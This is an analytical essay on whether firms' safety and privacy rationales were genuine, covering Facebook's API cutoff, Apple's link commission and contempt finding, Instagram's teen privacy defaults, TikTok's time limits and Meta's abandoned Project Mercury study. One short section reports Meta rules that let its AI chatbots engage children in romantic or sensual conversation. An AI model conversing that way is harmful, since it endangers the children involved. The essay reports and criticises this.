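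Facebook's announcement of 30 April 2014 was mostly about the new login. Five pages down, it mentioned that Facebook was "removing several rarely used endpoints", or data feeds. An internal email suggests that these included some of the feeds developers used most. If so, "rarely used" was wrong. When the cut-off took effect in 2015, executives told journalists that Facebook had studied how people felt about apps and chosen policies to build confidence in privacy.

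### Was privacy a false reason or a partial one?

Paul Grewal, a Facebook lawyer, replied that Six4Three had cherry-picked the documents and left out important context. He said that Facebook stood by the changes, which stopped people from sharing their friends' information with developers like the makers of Pikinis. That defense seems reasonable in the case of Pikinis. Grewal also said that Facebook had never sold people's data, but the emails are about trading access for advertising or data, which is a separate issue. If context is missing, the user research that executives mentioned in 2015 would be a good first place to look for it.

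Privacy and commercial interest both supported cutting off most of the 27,000 apps, so those decisions reveal little about Facebook's reasons. Exceptions such as Lyft reveal more, because Lyft got its access back even though its passengers' friends have much the same interest in privacy as the friends of Pikinis users. The criteria in the published emails are advertising spending, data in return, competition and the risk of bad press. None of these measures how well a partner protects data, so they don't support the possible defence that Facebook trusted large partners to handle data carefully under contract.

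Privacy does seem to have been a real concern. EFF, which was scathing about the documents, still thought privacy concerns were partly behind the new rules. Some staff had both privacy and commercial concerns. Chris Daniels, who worked on partnerships, thought a contacts app called Sync.me asked for too many permissions, and in the same discussion he worried it might replace some of Facebook's own functions.

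Privacy was most likely a partial reason. Commercial considerations seem to have decided which apps kept their access, and Facebook's public account omitted those considerations. The login story was closer to an after-the-fact reason, at least as an explanation for removing the APIs. This judgement rests on contemporaneous records that an opponent selected, and no court has tested it. A privacy review from 2012 or 2013 that recommended the same restrictions could change this judgement.

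### Apple's 27% commission

A judge heard Apple's explanation before ordering the company to produce documents. Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of its App Store. Apple took 30% of digital purchases made through its payment system and barred developers from directing customers to other ways of paying. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that this ban broke California's unfair competition law and issued an injunction against it. Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reprints the injunction and the main rulings that followed.

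Apple began allowing outside links in January 2024, with a 27% commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. It justified the commission as payment for the technology and intellectual property that developers use wherever the customer pays.

On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple kept $3 and the developer got $7. On a purchase through an outside link, Apple took $2.70, leaving the developer $7.30 before payment processing. If processing cost 5%, or 50 cents, the developer would keep $6.80, less than from the in-app purchase, even without offering the customer a discount. The developer earned more through a link only if processing cost less than 3%. By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

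At hearings in 2024 Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, testified that Apple had chosen the 27% commission on 16 January 2024, the day it announced the new terms. Apple also pointed to a report by Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, which estimated what Apple's services were worth to developers. Gonzalez Rogers then ordered Apple to produce its internal documents about the decision and held further hearings in 2025.

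In her contempt order of 30 April 2025, the judge found that Apple had fixed the main terms, including the 27% commission, in July 2023. She wrote that Roman had lied under oath about the date and had falsely denied that Apple looked at what outside payment processing would cost developers. Apple had examined those costs, which exceeded the 3-point discount. Phil Schiller, the executive in charge of the App Store, had argued for complying with the injunction, but Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with the finance team. The judge treated the consultants' report as a justification produced after the fact and referred the case to federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt.

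Analysis Group's estimate of the value of Apple's services could be correct even if its report did not influence the commission. Apple had settled on 27% months earlier, so it would probably have charged that rate and not mentioned the report if the consultants had arrived at 10%. According to the judge's findings, the report was an after-the-fact reason, and also a pretext, because Apple used it to hide a wish to protect its revenue. The evidence is stronger than in Facebook's case because a court heard Apple's witnesses and compared their testimony with the company's records before reaching these findings.

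### Apple's warning screen

Customers who tapped a link to an outside payment page saw a full-screen notice that they were about to go to an external website, and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases made on the web. Apple defended the notice as protection for users. Some payment pages are fraudulent, and a customer who has only paid through Apple may not realise that a different company is handling the payment.

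The contempt order quotes messages between the staff who worked on the warning screen. One recommended the words "external website" because they sounded "scary, so execs will love it". Another suggested a change that would make the warning even worse, and a colleague urged them to keep going. Apple's witness said that "scary" meant encouraging the user to be careful, but the judge didn't believe it. Cook asked for a line saying that Apple's privacy and security standards did not apply to purchases on the web.

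These messages are stronger evidence than most remarks by junior employees, because the people who wrote them were designing the disputed screen and guessing what its approvers wanted. The judge also had evidence of how Apple chose between more and less obstructive designs, and concluded that Apple "at every turn chose the most anticompetitive option".

Security was at best a partial explanation for Apple's full-screen notice, and it left out the company's wish to keep customers paying through Apple. Security can explain why Apple showed customers a notice, but not why staff tried to make it frightening or why Apple chose a full screen over something smaller.

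### The appeals

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the contempt finding against Apple. It found no clear error in the conclusion that Apple had acted in bad faith, and held that the judge had properly considered documents that Apple claimed were privileged. It also agreed that the 27% commission had a prohibitive effect and so violated the injunction.

But Gonzalez Rogers had also banned Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that this ban, as it stood, was not a proper sanction for civil contempt. It told her to reconsider what Apple could charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). Apple's stated reason may therefore still justify a smaller commission, even though the courts found that Apple didn't choose 27% for that reason.

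The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). Apple argues that a court shouldn't punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). The U.S. Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the court, took a similar view of the legal standard without siding with either company (AppleInsider, 2026, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments*). Epic answered that Apple had deliberately circumvented the order and that Apple's proposed standard would lead to endless "whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

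Oral argument is due on 11 January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). Contrary to that headline, the Ninth Circuit found that two of Apple's restrictions on links also broke the letter of the injunction. A ruling for Apple on the legal standard could overturn some or all of the contempt finding, but it wouldn't by itself change the evidence that Apple set the commission in July 2023.

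### Phone numbers that users gave for security

Between 2013 and 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, for example by sending login codes. It also let advertisers use this information to target advertisements. In 2019 Twitter said that the advertising use might have been inadvertent. In May 2022 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission accused Twitter of deceiving more than 140 million users about how it used this information, and Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle the case.

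Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that Twitter had collected the data on the "pretext" of security. The settlement doesn't establish that security was a false reason, and the phone numbers did help to secure accounts. Twitter's statement is easier to criticize as a commitment about how it would use the data than as an account of why it collected it. People who provide a phone number to receive login codes care more about what the company will do with it than about why the company wanted it.

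Facebook also targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people had given it for login security, as EFF noted. It marketed Onavo Protect, an app it bought in 2013, as a way to keep web activity private, but internal slides show that it used data from the app to measure the reach of competitors such as Twitter and Vine. Apple removed Onavo from its store in 2018 for breaking the rules on data collection.

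### Separating the safety benefit from the commercial decision

In each of these cases, something the company wanted for commercial reasons came with a real or at least plausible safety benefit, which makes the public rationale hard to attack. Facebook's critics had to explain why they objected to a change that gave users more control, and much of what Facebook said about the new login was true. Staff who worked on login security could sincerely defend the changes as a whole without knowing how their colleagues had decided which apps would keep their access.

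Outsiders can ask whether the company could have provided the safety benefit without the commercial change. Facebook could have released the new login without removing any APIs. Apple could have shown a short, neutral notice and charged no commission, and Twitter could have kept the phone numbers it collected for security out of its advertising system. When the two parts can be separated this easily, the safety benefit can't explain the commercial part. There may still be an innocent explanation, since engineers often release unrelated changes together so that developers don't have to update their apps twice.

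Some decisions protect privacy or safety and also benefit the firm commercially, so their effects don't show why the firm made them. A rule that hides friends' data from every app protects privacy and hurts rivals. Secrecy about AI research, which OpenAI has defended on safety grounds, keeps methods from competitors as well as from people who would misuse them. In such cases, exceptions to the rule are the best evidence of the firm's reasons. If a firm makes exceptions for partners who pay but not for those who can show that they handle data safely, safety probably isn't what decides who gets access. If a rule has no exceptions, outsiders would need the decision records to learn why the firm adopted it.

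## Protections for young users that were refused, delayed or measured by publicity

In 2020 Instagram decided not to make teenagers' accounts private by default, and lawsuits have since made public much of what its staff wrote about the decision. Facebook's data rules and Apple's link rules helped those companies commercially, but Instagram would have lost users by making accounts private. Firms rarely announce that they have rejected a protection, and Instagram apparently gave no public rationale for this decision. Outsiders can still compare the internal records with what Instagram said later, when it launched a weaker version of the protection.

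Most of the quotations appear in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for six school districts that are suing Meta (the owner of Instagram and Facebook), TikTok, Snap and Google. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations to persuade a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to let the claims go to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026) let one district's claims go ahead. In it, Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence for a trial but did not decide whether the brief's account was correct. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Inside Telecom's *Meta Gave Sex-Trafficking Accounts 16 Chances, Unsealed Documents Show*.

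### Why Instagram didn't make teenagers' accounts private

In autumn 2019 Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles about unwanted contact. Almost all of them thought that new and younger users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended this for all teenagers, and also wanted Instagram to stop strangers from tagging them, mentioning them or adding them to group messages.

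Meta asked its growth team, which works on attracting and keeping users, what the company would lose by making accounts private. The team predicted that the change would "likely smash engagement" and asked the reason for it.

Researchers returned to the question in March 2020 and set out two options. Instagram could make all new accounts for teenagers private, which would protect more people from unwanted messages, or it could invite teenagers to choose a private account, with "less risk to engagement metrics". According to testimony cited in the brief, the growth team expected Instagram to lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if accounts were private by default. At the start of April, Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not create any new default settings for private accounts.

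The researchers were then asked to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". On 3 April they published an internal note supporting the existing settings. It argued that a change would keep new users from forming "positive connections with people they don't know", and mentioned growth only briefly. In private, the researchers called the decision "pretty much" the worst case and thought Meta should "man up and default people".

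The argument about positive connections looks like an after-the-fact reason, though Meta's staff wrote it for colleagues rather than the public. The surrounding messages show that the decision came first, but someone who found only the note of 3 April could easily think the decision was made to help young people meet each other. The messages don't rule out that someone had already considered the benefits of meeting strangers, which are real for some teenagers.

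When the proposal came back in August 2020, five teams (policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being) recommended launching immediately. Only the growth team recommended against it, predicting that after five years 2.2% fewer teenagers would use Instagram each day. Instagram did not launch the default that year, and staff later wrote that "the growth impact was too high".

Five teams wanted the change, but the sixth opposed it because of growth and got its way, so growth was almost certainly a decisive reason. It's less clear whether leadership thought it was giving up safety to gain users. The growth team doubted that private accounts had ever been "about increasing safety" and suspected colleagues of wanting good publicity, and leadership may have shared those doubts. The brief mostly attributes the decisions to "leadership", without saying who that was.

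### What the lawyers added

The brief mixes quotations with the lawyers' own conclusions, often in the same sentence.

| Subject | Document or testimony cited | What the lawyers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of private accounts | Testimony about a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenagers a year, and a message about a "potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth" | Meta "chose profits over safety" |
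| Note of 3 April 2020 | A request for a story to frame a decision already made | Leadership asked researchers to invent a rationalization |
| Unwanted messages | Testimony and a slide: private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day | A year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors |
| Teen Accounts, launched in 2024 | Meta's announcement | Public pressure and lawsuits may explain the change |

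The first conclusion is a fair summary, except that it leaves out the growth team's doubts about the benefit. The second fits the quotation, but the brief doesn't identify the writer, who could be a researcher sarcastically paraphrasing a politer request.

The third goes well beyond the evidence. The lawyers multiplied 5.4 million by 365, which gives 1.97 billion. But they first present the daily figure as covering unwanted interactions over direct message, without specifying that the senders were adults. Some were probably other teenagers. The calculation also assumes that the daily figure stayed the same all year.

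### The promise of March 2021

On 16 March 2021 Meta announced that it was restricting direct messages between teenagers and adults they didn't follow. An adult who tried to send one would see a notice saying they couldn't. Instagram also introduced a form of private-by-default setting that year, but only for new users under 16.

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that new users saw a screen asking whether they wanted a public or a private account, with "private" already selected, so private accounts weren't quite a default even for them. The brief cites Jayakumar's testimony for the claim that Meta expected this screen to produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of growth.

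In February 2022 Meta staff discovered that teenagers were still getting message requests from adults they had no connection with, "breaking [the] public commitment that we made". Half of all message requests to teenagers came from adults. Instagram's block on these requests didn't cover users whose age its software couldn't predict. It also let through senders who had given no age, or who were outside the United States and claimed to be teenagers. According to the brief, Meta never corrected its announcement.

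The 2021 announcement was a commitment rather than an explanation, and Meta failed to keep it. The gaps look more like poor engineering than deceit, at least until February 2022. After that, parents were relying on an announcement that Meta's staff knew was wrong.

One Meta employee wrote that the private default was about "looking good to regulators" so that they wouldn't block a version of Instagram for children under 13, and that the change had no detectable effect on Meta's safety measurements. Both remarks are weak evidence unless the employee had some part in the decision, though critics of Meta could cite the first and defenders the second.

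In September 2024, Meta announced Teen Accounts, promising protections for teenagers and "Peace of Mind for Parents". It did not extend private settings to all teenagers, including existing users, until the end of that year. The districts' lawyers suggest that only the pressure on Meta had changed since 2020. They inferred this from the timing, because the period for discovery had closed and they couldn't investigate. Meta's leaders may also have changed their minds about the risks, or may have come to expect a smaller loss of users.

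### Protections that almost nobody turned on

Defaults matter because few people change their settings. Only 0.08% of young Instagram users turned on a tool to limit comments and messages from strangers, according to Lieff Cabraser.

In 2019 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a test of hiding the number of likes on posts, a plan known internally as Project Daisy. He later said the aim was to "depressurize the experience". Meta's researchers found that hiding likes made people compare themselves with others less often. But in tests in early 2020, advertising revenue also fell by about 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Zuckerberg thought there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but he wasn't convinced that a full launch would be positive. Instagram released the feature in 2021 as an option that users had to find in their settings, and 0.72% of users turned it on.

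Mosseri's public rationale was well supported inside Meta. The researchers measured the benefit, and several employees argued strongly for it. The benefit wasn't enough to decide the matter, because Meta also considered the cost to its business. Nothing in the public announcement of a test suggested that it would.

Meta made a more misleading claim about Take a Break, a reminder to stop using Instagram after a set time. Its staff knew the tool would work best on by default, but Meta made it optional and forecast internally that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it. At the launch, Meta reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but left out how few teenagers that was. The adoption rate turned out to be 0.45%. If both figures apply to the same group, 45 of every 10,000 users turned on the reminders and about 41 kept them. The brief calls Meta's praise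 for the tool false, but nothing it quotes contradicts the 90% figure.

Facebook and Instagram also had a screen that showed people how long they had spent in the apps. By March 2020 staff knew it was counting the time wrongly. They considered removing it without a replacement, but worried about losing the "credibility we now have" with mental health partners. Meta kept the inaccurate counter, at least partly to protect its reputation.

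### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that changed people's faces in ways that would otherwise require surgery, and consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority of them recommended keeping the ban because of the filters' effects on body image and mental health, and many staff agreed.

A lawsuit by more than 30 states alleges that in April 2020 Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting about plastic surgery filters, vetoed the ban and dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic" (Aarons and Mekelburg, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters*). In May he told product teams to let people create and share the filters but not to promote them in Instagram's gallery. A senior executive wrote to him that this was the wrong decision "given the risks". The executive had two teenage daughters, one of whom had been in hospital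 partly because of body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance).

Zuckerberg later gave much the same reason in public and under oath. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" and that the anecdotes people had cited weren't clear evidence of harm (Lee, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, 2026). At a trial in Los Angeles in February, he described allowing the filters without recommending them as a "balance" (WYSU, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026).

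The internal word and the later testimony both express the idea that adults at Meta shouldn't decide how users may alter their own faces. Zuckerberg used the word in 2020, years before the trials, and it wasn't flattering enough to have been chosen for the press. The compromise also fits this idea, because if he had cared only about growth, he would have had no obvious reason to keep popular filters out of the gallery.

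But the public and internal reasons don't match completely. An internal document on the decision listed "competitiveness/growth" among its key considerations and warned that a ban would reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. One witness testified that banning the filters "would have felt like a competitive loss". Zuckerberg's quoted testimony doesn't mention this. If he would have lifted the ban even without any risk of losing users, he omitted a real reason, but it wasn't decisive. Otherwise, free expression was only part of his reason. The published material can't settle which is true, though his consistency over six years favours the first.

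Zuckerberg's description of the evidence as "anecdotal" is easier to criticize. Meta also had the experts' advice and a literature review that linked altered selfies to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders. He could reasonably have found this unconvincing, since a link doesn't prove that the filters cause the harm, but "anecdotal" understates the evidence. He may still have reported his motive honestly.

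Opposition to paternalism wouldn't explain why Instagram refused that same month to make teenagers' accounts private by default. Teenagers could have made their accounts public in the settings, so they would still have had the choice.

In 2023 Meta said that filters existed on every major platform and that it banned those that directly promoted cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss. A filter can reshape a face as surgery would without promoting surgery, so the statement is consistent with what Zuckerberg allowed. But readers could easily have thought it meant Meta had banned the kind of filter the states were complaining about.

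### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok said its time limit would help teenagers manage their time, but staff judged its success by whether it improved public trust, and it had little effect on use. In TikTok's tests, teenagers with the tool spent about 107 minutes a day on the app, down from 108.5, Allyn and colleagues reported. TikTok promoted the tool anyway and, according to Kentucky's complaint, did not revisit the issue.

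A TikTok project manager wrote that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the aim was to increase daily users and keep them. These remarks fit the public rationale if helping teenagers manage their time means informing them and letting them decide. The distinction appears in another internal document, which describes TikTok's focus as "agency" and the focus of Douyin, its Chinese sister app, as addiction. But TikTok's staff had also written that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time. If they believed this, they had little reason to expect much from a tool that teenagers could override.

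The best evidence of why TikTok chose this tool is an argument between two of its teams in late 2022, described by Lieff Cabraser. American and European politicians were criticizing the company over teenage addiction, and its government relations team urged it to release another screen-time tool soon, hoping to ease or divert the criticism. The trust and safety team proposed a hard cap on teenagers' use. Government relations preferred a default limit that teenagers could turn off, and TikTok adopted a 60-minute limit that they could bypass by entering a four-digit code.

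In TikTok's own focus groups, half of the teenagers wanted tools that they couldn't ignore. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, already had such a tool, which from 2021 limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Because China regulates children's internet use more strictly than the United States does, Douyin's limits show that TikTok had access to the technology, but not that it would have imposed such limits voluntarily.

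The districts' lawyers point to worries about losing "stay duration", the time people spend in the app, as the reason TikTok rejected a hard cap. TikTok also limited how much any screen-time tool could reduce use, though the figure is redacted in the court filing. The company could have had good reasons to reject a hard cap, since a 17-year-old may resent one and teenagers who lie about their age would escape it.

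Political pressure seems to have determined when TikTok released the tool and probably strongly influenced its design. Helping teenagers was most likely a real reason for some staff, especially those who had proposed the hard cap. The announcement therefore gave only part of the company's reasoning. In its reply to the leaked Kentucky documents, TikTok said it had launched its default limits voluntarily, which is true in the sense that no law required them.

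TikTok staff also discussed related tools in terms of publicity. They had to finish a set of parental controls, which they called a "PR defensive weapon" internally, by 23 March 2023 because Shou Chew, the chief executive, was due to testify to Congress that day. An executive described TikTok's videos urging people to take a break as a good talking point with policymakers, but "not altogether effective". The deadline for the parental controls suggests that the hearing, rather than any new evidence about children, determined their timing. That doesn't make the controls bad, and a deadline set by a hearing may be the only way a neglected team gets its work released.

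### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked.

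Reuters also reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which makes a mistake less likely, though one could plausibly explain a single bad line in a long document. The passages were part of the instructions Meta gave its staff and contractors, so they are strong evidence of what it permitted, whatever its other policies said. To learn why anyone wanted to permit it, outsiders would need earlier drafts and the comments of the people who approved them.

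### What two juries decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in February 2026. To decide whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, jurors considered whether specific safety statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, had misled users, according to Lee (2026) in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. They also reviewed a list of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, such as its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13 and how common posts about teenage suicide were.

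On 24 March the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta responded that it discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, though some gets through.

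As a court finding, the verdict is stronger evidence than the quotations in the districts' brief. But the jury decided whether Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were. It didn't have to decide why Instagram kept teenagers' accounts public or why Zuckerberg allowed the filters, and a company can mislead people about a danger without lying about its reasons for a decision.

Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the New Mexico jury that the company invests in safety because it is right and "good for business". Zuckerberg made a similar argument in Los Angeles, saying that people who have a bad experience won't keep using the product. Some internal research supports this argument. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. But the growth team's forecasts for private accounts contradict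 it, at least over five years. Safety is sometimes good for Meta's business, but the hard decisions were about protections that its staff expected to leave it with fewer users.

The Los Angeles jury considered a claim by a 20-year-old woman, identified as Kaley, that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had harmed her mental health. On 25 March it found Meta and YouTube negligent. By 10 votes to 2, jurors concluded that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). They awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The main findings were about the apps' design and the missing warnings, whereas jurors in New Mexico also weighed particular public statements.

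Meta said teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube said that the case misunderstood it and that it is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

### Appeals, orders and a settlement

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube said it would appeal too, and Meta promised to appeal the New Mexico verdict. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Inquirer that the companies had some strong grounds and that higher courts might reduce the verdicts or throw them out.

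In August 2026, after a second phase of the New Mexico case held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million. The order also requires five years of court-supervised changes. These include default privacy protections, hidden like counts, time limits for users under 18 and no overnight notifications to them, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. Years earlier, Meta's own staff had proposed several of these changes. Biedscheid did not order changes to Meta's algorithms, and Meta said it would appeal, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

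In a separate federal case, 29 states accused Meta of deceiving the public about whether its apps are addictive. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers compared Meta's denials with its internal documents. Meta had told the BBC in 2018 that wanting to make its products addictive played no part in their design. Davis told Congress in 2021 that she disagreed with calling the products addictive. But a 2019 presentation by Meta's researchers described addiction as common on Instagram.

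The presentation conflicts much more with Davis's statement than with the one to the BBC, because a company can find that its users are addicted without having wanted them to be. To contradict the BBC statement, the states would need evidence about what designers intended, such as an employee's message that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase use. Even that message describes the product's effect as one employee saw it, and that employee may not have designed anything. Gonzalez Rogers left the dispute for trial and made no finding about any particular statement.

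The parties settled during the trial. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in another case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

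The states' trial was about whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. It ended in a settlement, without a verdict on whether Meta had deceived anyone by denying that its apps were addictive.

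## Safety research that was stopped or withheld

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment to find out whether its apps made people unhappy, then abandoned it after a pilot. A survey can show that heavy users feel worse, but not whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first. Meta says the experiment's method failed, while the school districts suing Meta say the company hid the answer.

### Project Mercury

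Meta planned to choose people at random, ask them to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare them with others who kept using them. Meta would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine questionnaires with its own logs and data from participants' phones. According to documents quoted by Lieff Cabraser, the researchers considered this one of Meta's first causal studies of its effect on people's lives, and "of much higher quality" than outside research.

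In Meta's pilot study, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison", according to slides from September 2020. Meta ended the project. Internally, it blamed the result on "the existing media narrative around the company", meaning that bad press had led participants to expect to feel better. Nick Clegg, who ran global public policy, asked whether anyone could claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

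The word "causal" in headlines such as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) probably came from that last message. But the message was only about social comparison, the habit of measuring oneself against others, and didn't mention depression or anxiety. The brief doesn't report the size of the effects, the number of participants, whether the people who quit improved more than a control group, or any result for Instagram.

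The most widely repeated quotation came from an employee who asked whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The "if" suggests the employee may not yet have known the results. The remark shows that someone foresaw the accusation, but it does not show why Meta stopped the research.

In November 2025, after the brief became public, Meta explained why it had stopped the research. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the study had found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better without it. He said Meta had designed the research to overcome such expectations, had run a pilot to test the design, and had stopped because it didn't work, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025).

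### Is the objection sound?

A Facebook deactivation study can't have a true placebo, because participants know whether they have quit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, a study of restricting social media, similarly argues that the usual control group, people told to carry on as normal, may be a poor one because they have no reason to think the researchers expect them to improve.

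However, Stone's version of the finding doesn't show whether people felt better only because they expected to. Suppose 300 of 1,000 participants think Facebook is bad for them, and only those 300 feel better after a week away. That could happen because they expected to improve, or because Facebook had been making them miserable and they had noticed.

Researchers can do better than this, for instance by telling half the participants that people who quit usually feel bored and seeing whether the benefit shrinks, or by giving the control group something to quit too. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports two large experiments that used the second method before the 2020 U.S. election. One group left the platform for six weeks, and the controls left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and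 anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An effect of 0.060 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

Results from other experiments differ on how much people benefit from cutting back on social media. A chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) arguing that social media harms adolescents cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. Cutting back reduced depression by about 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. But *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* lists several trials that found no benefit, including one in which people gave up social media for up to four weeks. In another, people who left Instagram for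 a week became less depressed, but so did the controls.

Mercury's participants knew they had quit, which is a good reason to distrust the size of its result but not to dismiss it. Participants in the trials that found no benefit also knew they had quit, so expectations don't reliably produce a benefit by themselves. If Mercury confirmed other public studies, as Stone said, Meta's result was at least consistent with outside research.

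### Did the flaw end the study?

The strength of an objection doesn't show whether it was a company's real reason for acting. Stone's explanation came five years later, but it was probably a real reason, because the internal message about the media narrative had already made much the same point.

Whether a reason was decisive depends on what Meta would have done if the same study design had produced a result more favorable to the company. It would probably have continued, but an honest team might have done so too. Bad press should make quitting look more beneficial than it is, so a finding that people felt no better after a week away would have been more convincing, and the researchers would have had no reason to stop. The decision therefore doesn't show bad faith just because it depended on the result.

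Meta's next step is more informative. According to the brief, it halted the work "rather than investigate further", and the published excerpts don't mention any attempt at a better design. In Meta's favour, its own researchers co-authored Allcott and colleagues' experiments, which took place that same autumn and were eventually published. Perhaps Meta thought those experiments made Mercury unnecessary, though none of the quoted documents makes the connection. The study plan might settle the question. If it specified in advance what the pilot had to show, and the pilot fell short, Stone's account would be much stronger. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta opposed unsealing the underlying documents when the brief became public.

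Even if the flaw explains why Meta stopped, it doesn't explain why Meta never disclosed the result. It could have published the pilot with a warning about expectations. Many researchers don't publish failed pilots, but few of them are being questioned by the Senate about the same subject. In December 2020, senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if increased use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. Facebook answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety.

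The answer was misleading, because Facebook had just run an experiment that measured depression, and its 2019 research had found that young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety. The districts call the answer a lie. Mercury's published result doesn't quite prove that, since it isn't broken down by age or sex.

### The Instagram slides and Meta's notes on them

The public first saw some of that 2019 research in September 2021, through documents Frances Haugen had copied. One slide said, "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". Meta published the slides with its own annotations, pointing out that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems and that the surveys couldn't establish what had caused them. On the other 11 problems listed, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

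Meta was right that the percentage did not apply to all teenage girls. According to another internal slide, 32% of teenage girls felt worse because of Instagram "when they felt bad about their bodies". If half of all girls felt bad about their bodies, Instagram would have made 16% of all girls feel worse, or about one in six. That is still many people, and Meta's researchers had thought the finding worth putting in a headline for their colleagues.

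The researchers were furious about the annotations. One said that Meta was "absolutely throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent", and another said the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing". A third accepted that the company had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally. These objections don't make the annotations wrong, but they do suggest that Meta discovered some of the slides' faults only after outsiders had read them.

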